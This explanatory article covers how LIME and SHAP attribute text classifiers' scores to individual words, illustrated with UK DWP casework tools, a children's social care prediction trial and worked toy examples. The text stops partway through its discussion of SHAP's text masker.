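# LIME and SHAP explanations of text classifiers in administrative decisions, and what reviewers can learn from them

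## Text classifiers in casework and what a local explanation is

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "urgent" or "complaint", to a document. Public bodies use text classifiers to sort letters, messages and case notes, often before any official has opened them. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are methods for explaining a classifier's output for a single document. Both give each word a number for how far it moved the output, and software can then mark the most influential words in the document.

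The reviewers who would look at those marks are caseworkers who open a flagged letter, or tribunal members who hear an appeal. Most are not machine-learning specialists, and they know the rules and the file far better than they know statistics. A page with a few marked words looks usable to them, but whether they can use it depends on what the marks mean and on what people do after seeing them.

### From document to flag

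Most classifiers compute a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and use it to assign a label. The office that runs the classifier picks a threshold, and any document that scores above it is flagged. An official then opens the document and decides what to do. A lower threshold catches more of the cases that matter but also produces more false alarms, so the office must weigh staff time against the risk of missing a case.

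The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a simple classifier of this kind in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Claimants write to their case managers in an online journal, and the classifier scores each message for signs that the writer may be at risk of harm. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from October 2025, the tool scores about 2 million messages a month. Previously, experienced staff flagged messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

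The model is a logistic regression, one of the oldest and plainest kinds of classifier. Software searches the message for a list of words and phrases, each with its own weight, and turns the weights of the phrases it finds into a probability. In the standard form of such a model the sum is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the phrase occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, w is the weight of that phrase, and b is a constant that sets the score of a message with none of the phrases. The real weights are not in the record, so this example uses invented ones. The constant b is −5, "nowhere to sleep" weighs 2.5 and "can't cope" weighs 2. A message with both phrases has z = −0.5 and a score of about 0.38, so it is flagged if the threshold is 0.2. A message with only "nowhere to sleep" scores about 0.08 and is not flagged.

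For 2024, DWP reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for the tool's flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, and recall is the share of urgent messages that the tool flags. This means about 85 of every 100 flagged messages were not urgent, and the tool missed about 20 of every 100 urgent ones.

The two figures are easier to hold together with a whole month in view. DWP does not publish the number of urgent messages, but suppose there were 10,000 among the 2 million. The published rates would then give roughly these counts:

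| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 7,970 | 2,030 | 10,000 |
| Not urgent | 44,100 | 1,945,900 | 1,990,000 |
| Total | 52,100 | 1,947,900 | 2,000,000 |

On these numbers the tool labels about 97.7% of messages correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is close to useless when the thing being looked for is rare. Precision is low in the same table, but a flagged message is about thirty times as likely to be urgent as one picked at random, and DWP describes low precision as expected for an outcome this rare. The recall figure is more doubtful. It may rest on the same kind of labels as the training data, for which staff flagged only messages with certain key words. If so, the tool probably misses more than a fifth of urgent messages.

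Getting 85 wrong flags in 100 is tolerable here because of how the flags are used. A case manager reads every message whether or not the tool has flagged it, as PublicTechnology, a news site for the public sector, pointed out. A wrong flag therefore leads only to a few minutes of unnecessary hurry. The same precision would be harder to tolerate in a tool that opened fraud investigations.

Case managers see flagged messages in red on their dashboard, with a mark showing that the model applied the flag. They can add or remove flags. DWP does not mention showing them the phrases that produced a flag, although the weights of a logistic regression can be read directly.

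### A classifier with no list of phrases

DWP's second system processes "whitemail", the department's name for post that isn't on one of its own forms. A scanner turns the post, including handwriting, into text. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a record from November 2025, reports about 25,000 documents a day. One part of the system looks for people who may be vulnerable and assigns one of eight themes, such as financial hardship or domestic violence. Letters that raise no such concern go to a second part, which sorts them by subject, such as a change of address.

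The model behind both parts is BART-large-MNLI, a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) with about 406 million learned parameters. Its developers trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To use it as a classifier, an engineer turns each label into a statement, such as "this letter is about financial hardship", and the model computes the probability that the statement follows from the letter. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody has to supply thousands of labelled letters first. A word's contribution depends on the words around it, through 24 layers of calculation, so there is no list of phrases to consult.

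In its record, DWP writes that the scanner provides a "rationale" for each person it identifies, but this rationale is only the theme. An analytics team gets a daily report with a document number and a theme, checks it, and passes it to the relevant benefit team. Anyone who wants to know which sentence in a long letter suggested self-harm has to open the scan and look for it. The record does not describe any marking of words. DWP measured precision and recall during development, on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, but the record does not give the results. DWP adjusted the thresholds after daily manual checks in live use.

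The department says explicitly that the scanner neither makes nor influences decisions about benefit entitlement. It describes the journal tool's role as "prioritisation rather than decision making", with a member of staff always deciding the next step. Both statements are consistent with the designs, but the order in which an office reads its post also has consequences. Neil Couling, a DWP director general, told MPs that staff look at all 25,000 letters a day but take some time to get to them, and that the scanner highlights cases of vulnerability (Work and Pensions Committee, *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants*, 2025). A letter about suicide that the scanner misses is therefore subject to the same delay as the rest.

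### Local explanations and attributions

A caseworker who sees a red flag or a theme label on a letter may reasonably ask what in the letter caused it. A local explanation answers that question by accounting for one output for one document. A global explanation describes the classifier as a whole, for instance by listing the phrases with the largest weights across all messages. The two can differ. For example, "eviction" might be among the model's strongest phrases overall but play no part in how it classifies a message that never mentions the word.

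LIME and SHAP produce local explanations by giving each word or phrase a number, called an attribution, for its share in the score. A positive attribution means the word or phrase pushed the score towards the label, and a negative one means it pushed the score away.

Both methods use perturbation. They run the classifier on copies of the document with some words deleted or masked, and record how the score changes. They are model-agnostic, meaning they need no access to the model's weights or code, so the same procedure works on DWP's logistic regression and on a transformer with 406 million parameters. This suits a public body that has bought a classifier and cannot see inside it. Gradient-based methods, the main alternative, need access to the model's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input.

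Deleting a word and measuring the change in score is not enough to determine how much that word contributed, as the invented journal message shows. With both phrases present, the score was 0.38. Deleting "nowhere to sleep" lowers it by 0.33, and deleting "can't cope" instead lowers it by 0.30. Deleting both lowers it by only 0.37, not the 0.63 those drops add up to, because deleting either one already brings the score close to zero. Each phrase raises the score more when the other is present, so an explanation needs a rule for dividing their joint effect. LIME and SHAP use different rules, which is one reason they can mark the same letter differently.

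An attribution also explains only the score. If an office lowers its threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, the invented message changes from unflagged to flagged, but its attributions stay the same. A complete explanation of why it was flagged would then have to include the threshold.

In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations explaining models too complex to read directly to make sure that the technique they use gives a "reliable and accurate representation of the system's behaviour". Researchers call this property faithfulness. The standard is demanding because the words an explanation marks can look sensible to a caseworker without being the words that moved the score.

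### What an explanation cannot repair

An explanation can faithfully show how a classifier reached a score even when the score is wrong. Researchers studying children's social care in England gave an early warning about this, although they tested predictions rather than explanations.

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, worked with four local authorities to build models to predict whether a child's case would escalate, for example to a child protection plan. Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and colleagues published the results in September 2020. Some of the models used only structured data, and others added text from social workers' reports and assessments. The team decided in advance that a model needed an average precision of at least 0.65 to pass. Average precision summarises a model's precision across all possible thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered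 0.65 too low for real use but a fair minimum. None of the 24 models reached it, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021).

Ten of the 24 models did score above 0.65 on another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen at-risk case higher than a randomly chosen case not at risk. The researchers called this result an "easy win". For seven of the eight outcomes, only 2 to 7% of cases were at risk, and a model can do fairly well on AUC by being right about the large majority that are not.

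Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. For 100 children at risk, that would mean about 20 correct flags, 30 wrong ones and 80 at-risk children with no flag. The models' precision, around 40%, is well above that of DWP's journal tool, but their recall is far below the tool's, and missed cases are the more serious error in child protection. The researchers worried that a missing flag could discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

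Adding the text improved some models and made others worse. Sanders had expected better results because text had helped considerably in his earlier study of a single borough. He attributed the result to changes in record systems, practice and staff, which mean that wording that predicted an outcome in one year's reports may not predict it a few years later.

If these models had come with LIME or SHAP, the marked words might have helped a social worker see that the model had relied on something irrelevant in the 30 wrong flags. A system that explains its flags would have shown nothing for the 80 missed children, because they were never flagged. This is an inference from the error rates, since nobody in the trial tested explanations, but it is hard to avoid. The trial's scores are also a poor guide to what a model built today could reach, because language models have become much stronger since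 2020. Even so, an office should ask for a tool's false positives and false negatives before it asks how the tool's output will be explained. *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare*, a briefing paper from 2025, describes authorities that increasingly see such tools as a way to target scarce services.

### Who uses LIME and SHAP on text

Specialists are familiar with both methods. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models, ten from industry and five from universities. Eight named SHAP among the methods they used, seven named LIME, and six named gradient-based methods. One data scientist had found such methods helpful for seeing why a model accepted or rejected a claim. However, 11 of the 15 considered the methods they used insufficient for their purposes.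 They complained that there was no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and that what made sense to them could be unclear to clients. The sample is small, and the researchers chose people with experience of explanation methods, so we cannot tell from these counts how common LIME and SHAP are in general. None of the interviewees worked for a public body.

Documented uses of LIME or SHAP on text in live administrative decisions are scarce. The nearest well-described case uses a model that does not process text. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines a system that the Swedish Public Employment Service launched in 2020 to help decide which jobseekers to enrol in a support programme. A neural network uses 26 variables, including age and education, together with data about the jobseeker's postal area, to estimate their chance of finding work within six months. The caseworker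 sees a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors, and the letter to the jobseeker names the top four. The agency always puts length of unemployment first and ranks the rest with LIME.

LIME has already shaped official letters. But unlike a factor such as age, which means the same thing in every file, a word in a letter takes much of its meaning from the words around it. For this sort of reason, Dhaini and colleagues caution against assuming that findings about explanations for other kinds of data also hold for text.

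Text classifiers that public bodies have disclosed more recently rely on human checking instead. *Key Work quality assurance automation*, published in September 2025 by the prison and probation service for England and Wales (HMPPS), describes a model that grades about 80,000 case notes a month for the quality of staff sessions with prisoners. Managers see a grade from 0 to 4, with no words highlighted in the note. If a prison challenges the grade, a person rereads the note. The model also uses the note's length as a separate input, which would complicate any explanation that works by deleting words, because each deletion also shortens the note.

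*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system that sorts citizens' appeals to a Russian-language government agency into complaints, applications and proposals. Here, too, an operator checks every label. On 1,500 test appeals, the deployed model was right 78% of the time, compared with 67% for individual operators. Average handling time fell from 22.5 to 10.25 minutes, nearly all of it now spent on human verification. Beskorovainyi, who led the product's development, attributes the time saved to what the operator sees and how quickly the operator can confirm it. The paper describes no word-level explanation, so the operator checks the suggested category against the appeal itself.

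Some uses may be unknown outside the office. The UK government requires central government organisations to publish a record for tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about them, with exemptions such as national security. The requirement does not cover local councils, and a record can omit a display that staff see. Academic work does little to fill the gap. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) notes that public administration researchers have not yet widely adopted interpretable machine learning.

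Much of the evidence about LIME and SHAP on text therefore comes from research settings, where the documents are often public datasets and the readers are not officials handling cases. Even systems designed for reviewers may not have been tested on them. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) presents a research system that grades how sensitive a document is. The system combines key words, LIME and SHAP to select evidence for the grade, and a small language model then turns that evidence into a written justification for a human reviewer. Its developers have not measured whether these justifications match the classifier's behaviour or help the reviewer.

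## How LIME scores the words of a document

LIME divides a score among words by fitting a second, much simpler model that imitates the classifier on documents similar to the one under review. This surrogate model is a weighted sum of words, and its weights are the attributions a caseworker would see as marked words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the aim as a compromise between matching the classifier's scores closely near the document and keeping the surrogate short enough for a person to take in. Because the surrogate only has to be accurate near that document, it may be badly wrong about another.

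Most of the choices in the method are settings in the software that LIME's developers released with it. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out mathematically what the default settings produce. With their results, one can compare LIME's numbers with the right answer, at least for classifiers simple enough to have a known one.

### From a message to marked words

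LIME first splits the document into words and lists the distinct ones. According to the package documentation, it splits by default at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so "can't" becomes "can" and "t". A caseworker may then find a stray "t" among the marked words.

LIME then makes 5,000 perturbed documents by default. For each one, it draws a number between 1 and the number of distinct words, with every number equally likely, picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. If "not" appears four times in a letter, all four are deleted together, and the explanation has a single score for "not". The documentation advises changing this default for classifiers that use word order, such as the transformer that DWP uses on its post. LIME then treats each position separately and replaces each deleted word with a placeholder.

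LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words, so about half of the perturbed documents have lost more than half of their words. Many no longer read like anything a person would write. In an April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, one of LIME's developers gave the example of "I hate this movie", whose perturbed versions include "I this movie" and "I movie".

Next, the classifier scores every perturbed document. LIME uses the probability for one label, so a classifier with several labels needs a separate explanation for each. This step takes the most computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier with 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a large transformer takes much longer per document. Explaining all 25,000 items of post that DWP scans in a day would take 125 million runs of the classifier, so an office would probably explain only the flagged items.

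LIME then gives each perturbed document a weight according to how close it is to the original. It represents each document as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word still present, and measures the cosine distance between the two lists, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The original's list is all ones, so the distance depends only on how many words are missing. If s of the d distinct words have gone, the weight is:

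weight = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

The number ν is the bandwidth, or kernel width. It sets how quickly the weight falls as words disappear. The default in the code is 25, but the code also multiplies the distance by 100, so the same default is 0.25 in Mardaoui and Garreau's notation. The formula gives these weights at the default and at two other bandwidths that they tried:

| Share of distinct words deleted | ν = 0.05 | ν = 0.25 (default) | ν = 0.35 |
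|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 50% | almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 75% | almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

With LIME's default settings, a copy of a letter with half its distinct words removed still gets about half the weight of a nearly intact copy. The "local" explanation is therefore based on a wide range of documents, including many that differ greatly from the original letter.

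The last calculation is a weighted ridge regression. It looks for the coefficients β that make this total as small as possible:

Σ weightᵢ × (scoreᵢ − predictionᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

Here the prediction is an intercept plus the coefficients of the words present in perturbed document i. The final term is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and λ is 1 by default. With 5,000 perturbed documents and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty has little effect, so Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis.

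By default, the caseworker sees only the ten largest coefficients, positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues built in this limit because nobody can make sense of hundreds of weighted words. The software selects the words first and then fits the surrogate to those words alone. Because LIME's sampling tends to keep or remove words together, the coefficients of the selected words include some of the effect of the omitted ones. An office that changes the display from six words to ten may therefore change the coefficients as well as the length of the list. The software also selects words by a different procedure when the limit is six or fewer.

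### A message with four scores

Take the message "I do not feel safe", and suppose that only "not" and "safe" affect its urgency score. The classifier then has four possible scores, shown here with the predictions of a surrogate fitted to them:

| Words present | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | −0.0625 |
| "not" only | 0.20 | 0.3625 |
| "safe" only | 0.05 | 0.2125 |
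| both | 0.80 | 0.6375 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this fit simplifies LIME's sampling by weighting the four versions equally, and it omits the ridge penalty. Each word's coefficient is then the average of its effect with and without the other word. Adding "not" raises the score by 0.10 when "safe" is absent and by 0.75 when it is present, so the coefficient of "not" is 0.425. Adding "safe" lowers the score by 0.05 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.60 when it is present, so its coefficient is 0.275. The intercept must make the average prediction equal the average score of 0.2875, so it is 0.2875 − 0.2125 − 0.1375 = −0.0625.

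For the full message, the surrogate predicts −0.0625 + 0.425 + 0.275 = 0.6375, but the classifier's score is 0.80. The surrogate misses the other three scores by the same amount, 0.1625, and one of its predictions is a negative probability. No choice of coefficients would remove these errors, because the classifier responds to the combination "not … safe" and a sum with one number per word cannot represent the joint effect of two words.

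By itself, "safe" is mildly reassuring and lowers the score. In this message it makes the score much higher, so its positive coefficient is correct. But a caseworker who sees "safe" marked as a sign of urgency could easily conclude that the classifier handles the word incorrectly, because the marks don't show that the two words work as a pair.

Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas also give the values LIME would approach with its real sampling of all five words. At the default bandwidth, and with a very large number of perturbed documents, "not" gets about 0.52 and "safe" about 0.37. The two coefficients happened to equal the words' Shapley values, which SHAP is designed to compute, when the weights were equal, but they no longer do with LIME's own weights. The surrogate's prediction for the full message rises only to about 0.68. "I", "do" and "feel" get about −0.03 each, though they have no effect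 on the score. Earlier work had proved that LIME gives an unused variable exactly zero on tables of data. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, and the toy message shows that it fails when words act in combination. The coefficients of these unused words are small and shrink as the document gets longer, so such words would rarely reach the top of a list of marked words.

The blog post suggests estimating the score a document would get without certain words by subtracting their coefficients from its score. In its example, a classifier gives a document a score of 0.57, and deleting two words with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 brings the score close to 0.31. For the toy message, the equal-weight coefficients imply that deleting "safe" should lower the score from 0.80 to about 0.53, but the score actually falls to 0.20. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how nearly the words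 act independently, which a reviewer cannot tell from the coefficients.

The software calculates two figures that help show how well the surrogate fits. One is the surrogate's prediction for the original document, which anyone can compare with the classifier's real score. The other is R², the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate reproduces, which is about 0.71 for the four equally weighted versions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the document, and they proposed showing users an estimate of the fit. An office that displays the marked words without that estimate omits the only warning that LIME itself produces.

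### Classifiers with a known right answer

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a transformer, so LIME's scores can't be checked against them. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore studied LIME on classifiers that a person can read directly. If LIME failed on those, there would be little reason to trust it on more complex ones.

One kind they studied is the linear model over TF-IDF values. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) is a long-established way of turning a document into numbers. A word gets a high value if it is frequent in the document and rare in the collection the document comes from. In the version they analysed, a word that occurs m times in the document has the value m × v, where:

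v = log((N + 1) / (Nⱼ + 1)) + 1

N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 9,999 letters, a word found in all of them has v = 1, and a word found in only 99 has v ≈ 5.6. The last step divides every value in the document by the same number so that their squares add up to 1.

A linear model multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a weight and adds up the results. The right answer is then plain, since a word's share of the score is its weight times its value. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's coefficient is approximately:

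1.36 × the model's weight × the word's TF-IDF value

The factor is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words correctly but overstates each word's contribution by about a third. A word that contributes 0.30 to the score gets a coefficient of about 0.41.

The factor comes from the final division in the TF-IDF calculation, which makes the squares of a document's values add up to 1. When LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words therefore rise. In perturbed documents that contain a given word, its value is on average about 1.22 times the original. In those that also contain a second given word, LIME has deleted fewer words on average, and the figure is about 1.15. The regression combines the two as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, which is 1.36 before rounding.

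This derivation assumes a very large bandwidth and a document in which no single word dominates. Mardaoui and Garreau still found that the formula closely matched LIME's output at the default bandwidth when they ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words. The match was worse at a bandwidth of 0.05, where the formula's values were too large.

The other classifiers they studied are rules about which words are present. If a rule returns 1 whenever a certain word occurs, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. Another rule returns 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words, and a wide bandwidth, their formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each. In 100 runs at the default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, these three words again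 got the large coefficients and the rest stayed near zero.

The word "about" gets a nonzero coefficient even though deleting it from the actual review changes nothing, because "food" is enough to satisfy the rule. The coefficient reflects perturbed documents in which "food" is also deleted. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a short set of words sufficient to keep the classifier's output. On a rule of the same form, Anchors returned only the sufficient word, while LIME marked all three. Both answers are defensible, but a reviewer who takes a mark from LIME to mean that the flag would disappear without that word will sometimes be wrong.

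Lopardo and Garreau also note that when a rule requires several words together, LIME gives them equal coefficients, however often each one occurs. This applies to classifiers that search for phrases, as DWP's journal tool does. If "nowhere to sleep" raises a message's score, deleting any of the three words breaks the phrase, so LIME would give "to" the same attribution as "sleep", provided that neither word otherwise affects the score. A caseworker who saw the three words marked side by side in the message would probably guess the phrase, but in a ranked list "to" would look like a mistake.

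Mardaoui and Garreau's results extend a little further because LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, apart from random variation in the sampling. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of its trees' explanations. Logistic regression is a harder case because it passes its sum through an S-shaped curve. Lopardo and Garreau tested such models on three sets of reviews and found that LIME was better than Anchors at picking out the words that contributed most.

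These results are reassuring, but they concern classifiers that don't need LIME. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extended the analysis to a classifier based on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weight some words in a text more than others. LIME's coefficient for a word is close to zero when the word has about the same effect as the placeholder that replaces it. This can happen even when the classifier gives the word a large attention weight, because later calculations may cancel the word's influence. In that respect LIME is a better guide than the attention weights. The proof covers a simplified model and documents in which no word occurs twice, so it doesn't extend directly to a 24-layer classifier used on claimants' letters.

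### The bandwidth can change a word's sign

The bandwidth is the main free setting in LIME, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose it. They found the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one Yelp review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. If the document had been a claimant's message, LIME would have scored the same word as evidence against urgency at one setting and for it at another, even though the message and the classifier were unchanged.

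A variation on the toy message shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is 0.40 with neither word, 0.40 with "not" alone, 0.05 with "safe" alone and 0.70 with both. "Safe" then lowers the score by 0.35 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.30 when "not" is present. When LIME samples the five-word message at the default bandwidth, it gives "safe" a coefficient of about 0.07. As the bandwidth becomes very large, the coefficient falls to about −0.06, because a wider bandwidth gives more weight to perturbed documents that have lost many of their words, and these are more likely to be missing "not".

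Both signs are calculated correctly, but each is an average over a different set of imaginary messages, and the reviewer is interested in only one real message. A very narrow bandwidth would keep the average closer to that message, but it would also give almost all the perturbed documents weights close to zero, leaving the regression little data to fit. *GLIME* (2023) shows that the ridge penalty can then dominate and pull the coefficients towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau suggested that this may be why their formula gave values that were too large at 0.05.

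Changing the bandwidth sometimes has little effect. For the rule about "food", Mardaoui and Garreau compared bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35 and found that the coefficients changed slightly but stayed in the same order. The bandwidth probably matters most for words whose effect depends heavily on the words around them, and "not" is the obvious example in letters about people's circumstances.

Later research has not settled how to choose the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) says that the question is still under discussion and that it is difficult, if not impossible, to specify a reasonable width when the shape of the classifier's response is unknown, as it usually is for an office using LIME on a purchased system. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in kernel width could alter the coefficients considerably in a test on 1,000 German credit records, though LIME measures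 distance differently for tables than for text. Some variants of LIME set the width automatically. One of them, OptiLIME, aims to balance the stability of explanations against their fit to the classifier, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of such variants. An office using such a variant does not have to pick a width by hand, but somebody still has to decide how much fit to give up for stability.

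A public body can at least fix the bandwidth before it explains any cases, record it with each explanation, and rerun LIME on a sample of documents at other bandwidths. If the sign of a word's weight changes within a plausible range of bandwidths, a caseworker should not treat that word as evidence for or against the classification.

### How many perturbed documents are enough

LIME draws its perturbed documents at random, so its coefficients vary somewhat from one run to the next. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they settle around fixed values as the number of perturbed documents grows. Without its numerical constants, the main part of their condition on that number, n, is:

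n ≥ M² × d⁹ × exp(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

M is an upper bound on the classifier's score, so it equals 1 when the score is a probability, and d is the number of distinct words. If the condition holds, the coefficients are within a distance ε of their fixed values with probability at least 1 − η.

At the default bandwidth, 10/ν² is 160, and exp(160) is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a message with 30 distinct words, d⁹ is about 2 × 10¹³. The guarantee would therefore require more than 10⁸² perturbed documents, but LIME uses 5,000. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the requirement by at least 512.

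The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice LIME needs far fewer perturbed documents. In simulations on reviews of 29 and 35 distinct words, the coefficients matched the theory with only the default 5,000 perturbed documents. The results for a review with 52 distinct words looked no worse. With only 50 perturbed documents, however, the explanations varied wildly. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the ninth power comes from their method of proof and that a better argument would lower it.

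Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant documents get low weights. *GLIME* points out that, with a small bandwidth, this weighting makes most of the documents LIME runs hardly count. It proposes drawing mostly documents already close to the original, which leads to the same final coefficients with far fewer runs.

For an office, the open question is whether these results hold for long documents. A short journal message may have 30 distinct words, but a letter of two or three pages can have several hundred, well beyond anything in these simulations. The theorem offers no practical guarantee at that size, and the simulations used simple rules and linear models. The obvious precaution for a long letter is to generate more perturbed documents. This reduces the random variation but requires more runs of the classifier, and it has no effect on errors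 that come from the bandwidth or from giving each word in a combination a single number.

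## How SHAP divides a score among words

SHAP divides the score by a rule from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of sharing out what a group earns together, and has no bandwidth. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1951, and the shares it produces are called Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to classifiers and proved that no other way of giving each word one number has the same three properties. The proof is the best argument for preferring SHAP to LIME, but it takes the scores of incomplete documents as given, and somebody has to decide how to represent a document with words missing.

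### The Shapley value

Imagine that the players join a group one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which the group's earnings change on their arrival. What a player receives then depends on who is already there. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For player i in a game with M players, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

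The sum runs over every coalition S, which is any group of players without i, including the empty group. The function v gives the value of a coalition, so the second bracket is the value i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of the M! possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (M − |S| − 1)! orders.

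SHAP treats the words in a document as players in a cooperative game. A coalition is any subset of those words, and its value is the classifier's score for a copy of the document in which only those words are visible. The baseline is the score when no words are visible, and the value of the full coalition is the document's real score.

The message "I do not feel safe" scored 0.10 with neither "not" nor "safe", 0.20 with "not" alone, 0.05 with "safe" alone and 0.80 with both. The other words have no effect, so only two orders matter:

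| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "safe" adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "safe" | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.70 |
| "safe", then "not" | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.70 |

The two attributions add up to 0.70, the difference between the baseline of 0.10 and the score of 0.80. Adding "I", "do" or "feel" doesn't change the score, whatever order the words are added in, so SHAP gives each of them zero. With its default settings, LIME gave them about −0.03 each.

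SHAP treats "safe" as evidence of urgency, although the word lowers the score on its own. Alone, "not" adds 0.10 and "safe" subtracts 0.05, so the remaining 0.65 of the 0.70 appears only when both words are present. The Shapley value divides this joint effect equally, adding 0.325 to each word's own effect, which changes the value for "safe" from −0.05 to 0.275.

A different package, shapiq, can report the joint effect separately by calculating values for pairs of words as well as for single words. Its guide, *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, sets up the same game with words as players. A display for this message could show 0.10 and −0.05 for the single words and 0.65 for the pair. The difficulty is the number of pairs, since a 30-word message has 435.

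### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee start from explanations they call additive. An additive explanation consists of a constant and one number per word. Its prediction for a document with some words hidden is the constant plus the numbers of the visible words. LIME's surrogate has this form, and so do the explanations of five other methods they examined. They then require an additive explanation to have three properties.

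**Local accuracy** means that the constant and the numbers for all the words add up to the classifier's score for the complete document. LIME lacks this property, since its surrogate predicted about 0.68 for a message that the classifier scored at 0.80.

**Missingness** means that an input absent from the original document gets zero. It does little work here, because all six methods already have it.

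**Consistency** means that if a word adds at least as much to the score in a second classifier as in the first, whichever other words are visible, its attribution must not be lower in the second. An office would want this when a supplier retrains a classifier, because otherwise a word could add more to the score than before and still receive a lower attribution.

The theorem, adapted from older results in game theory, is that the Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb, and a regression that uses them doesn't produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee conclude that LIME must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

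The theorem guarantees a single correct division of the score only for a given way of turning a set of visible words into an input for the classifier. Hiding words in a different way defines a different game, with a different division as the only correct one.

In the toy message, the method of removing words can change which word ranks as more important. Suppose the scores so far came from deleting words, so that "safe" alone was scored in "I do feel safe" and got 0.05. Now suppose a mask replaces the missing word instead, so the classifier receives "I do [mask] feel safe", where the masked word could well be "not". Say this version scores 0.30 and the other three scores stay the same. "Not" then adds 0.10 or 0.50, an average of 0.30, and "safe" adds 0.20 or 0.60, an average of 0.40. The total is still 0.70, but "safe" is now the more important word. The message and the classifier are unchanged,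 and both explanations have all three properties.

SHAP values add up under any choice of mask, including a bad one, so a correct total doesn't show that an explanation is right.

### What an absent word looks like

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in an explanation based on Shapley values. They distinguish three common versions. The conditional version averages the classifier's scores over documents that contain the visible words, which fills the gaps with text that would plausibly accompany those words. The marginal version fills the gaps with material from other documents, whether or not it fits. The single-reference version puts the same fixed filler in every gap. The conditional and marginal versions give the same result only if the inputs are independent of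 each other, and words are far from independent, since a reader who sees "nowhere to" expects "sleep", "go" or "live" to follow.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. It needs a good model of how people write, so they proposed approximations that are easier to compute. The SHAP package makes a much simpler choice for text. According to the documentation of SHAP's text masker, the part of the software that hides words, it creates only one masked copy for each set of visible words and does no averaging. This is the single-reference version. The filler is the classifier's own mask token if it has one, and an ellipsis if it doesn't. (A token is a unit of text that the classifier processes, often a word or part of a word.)

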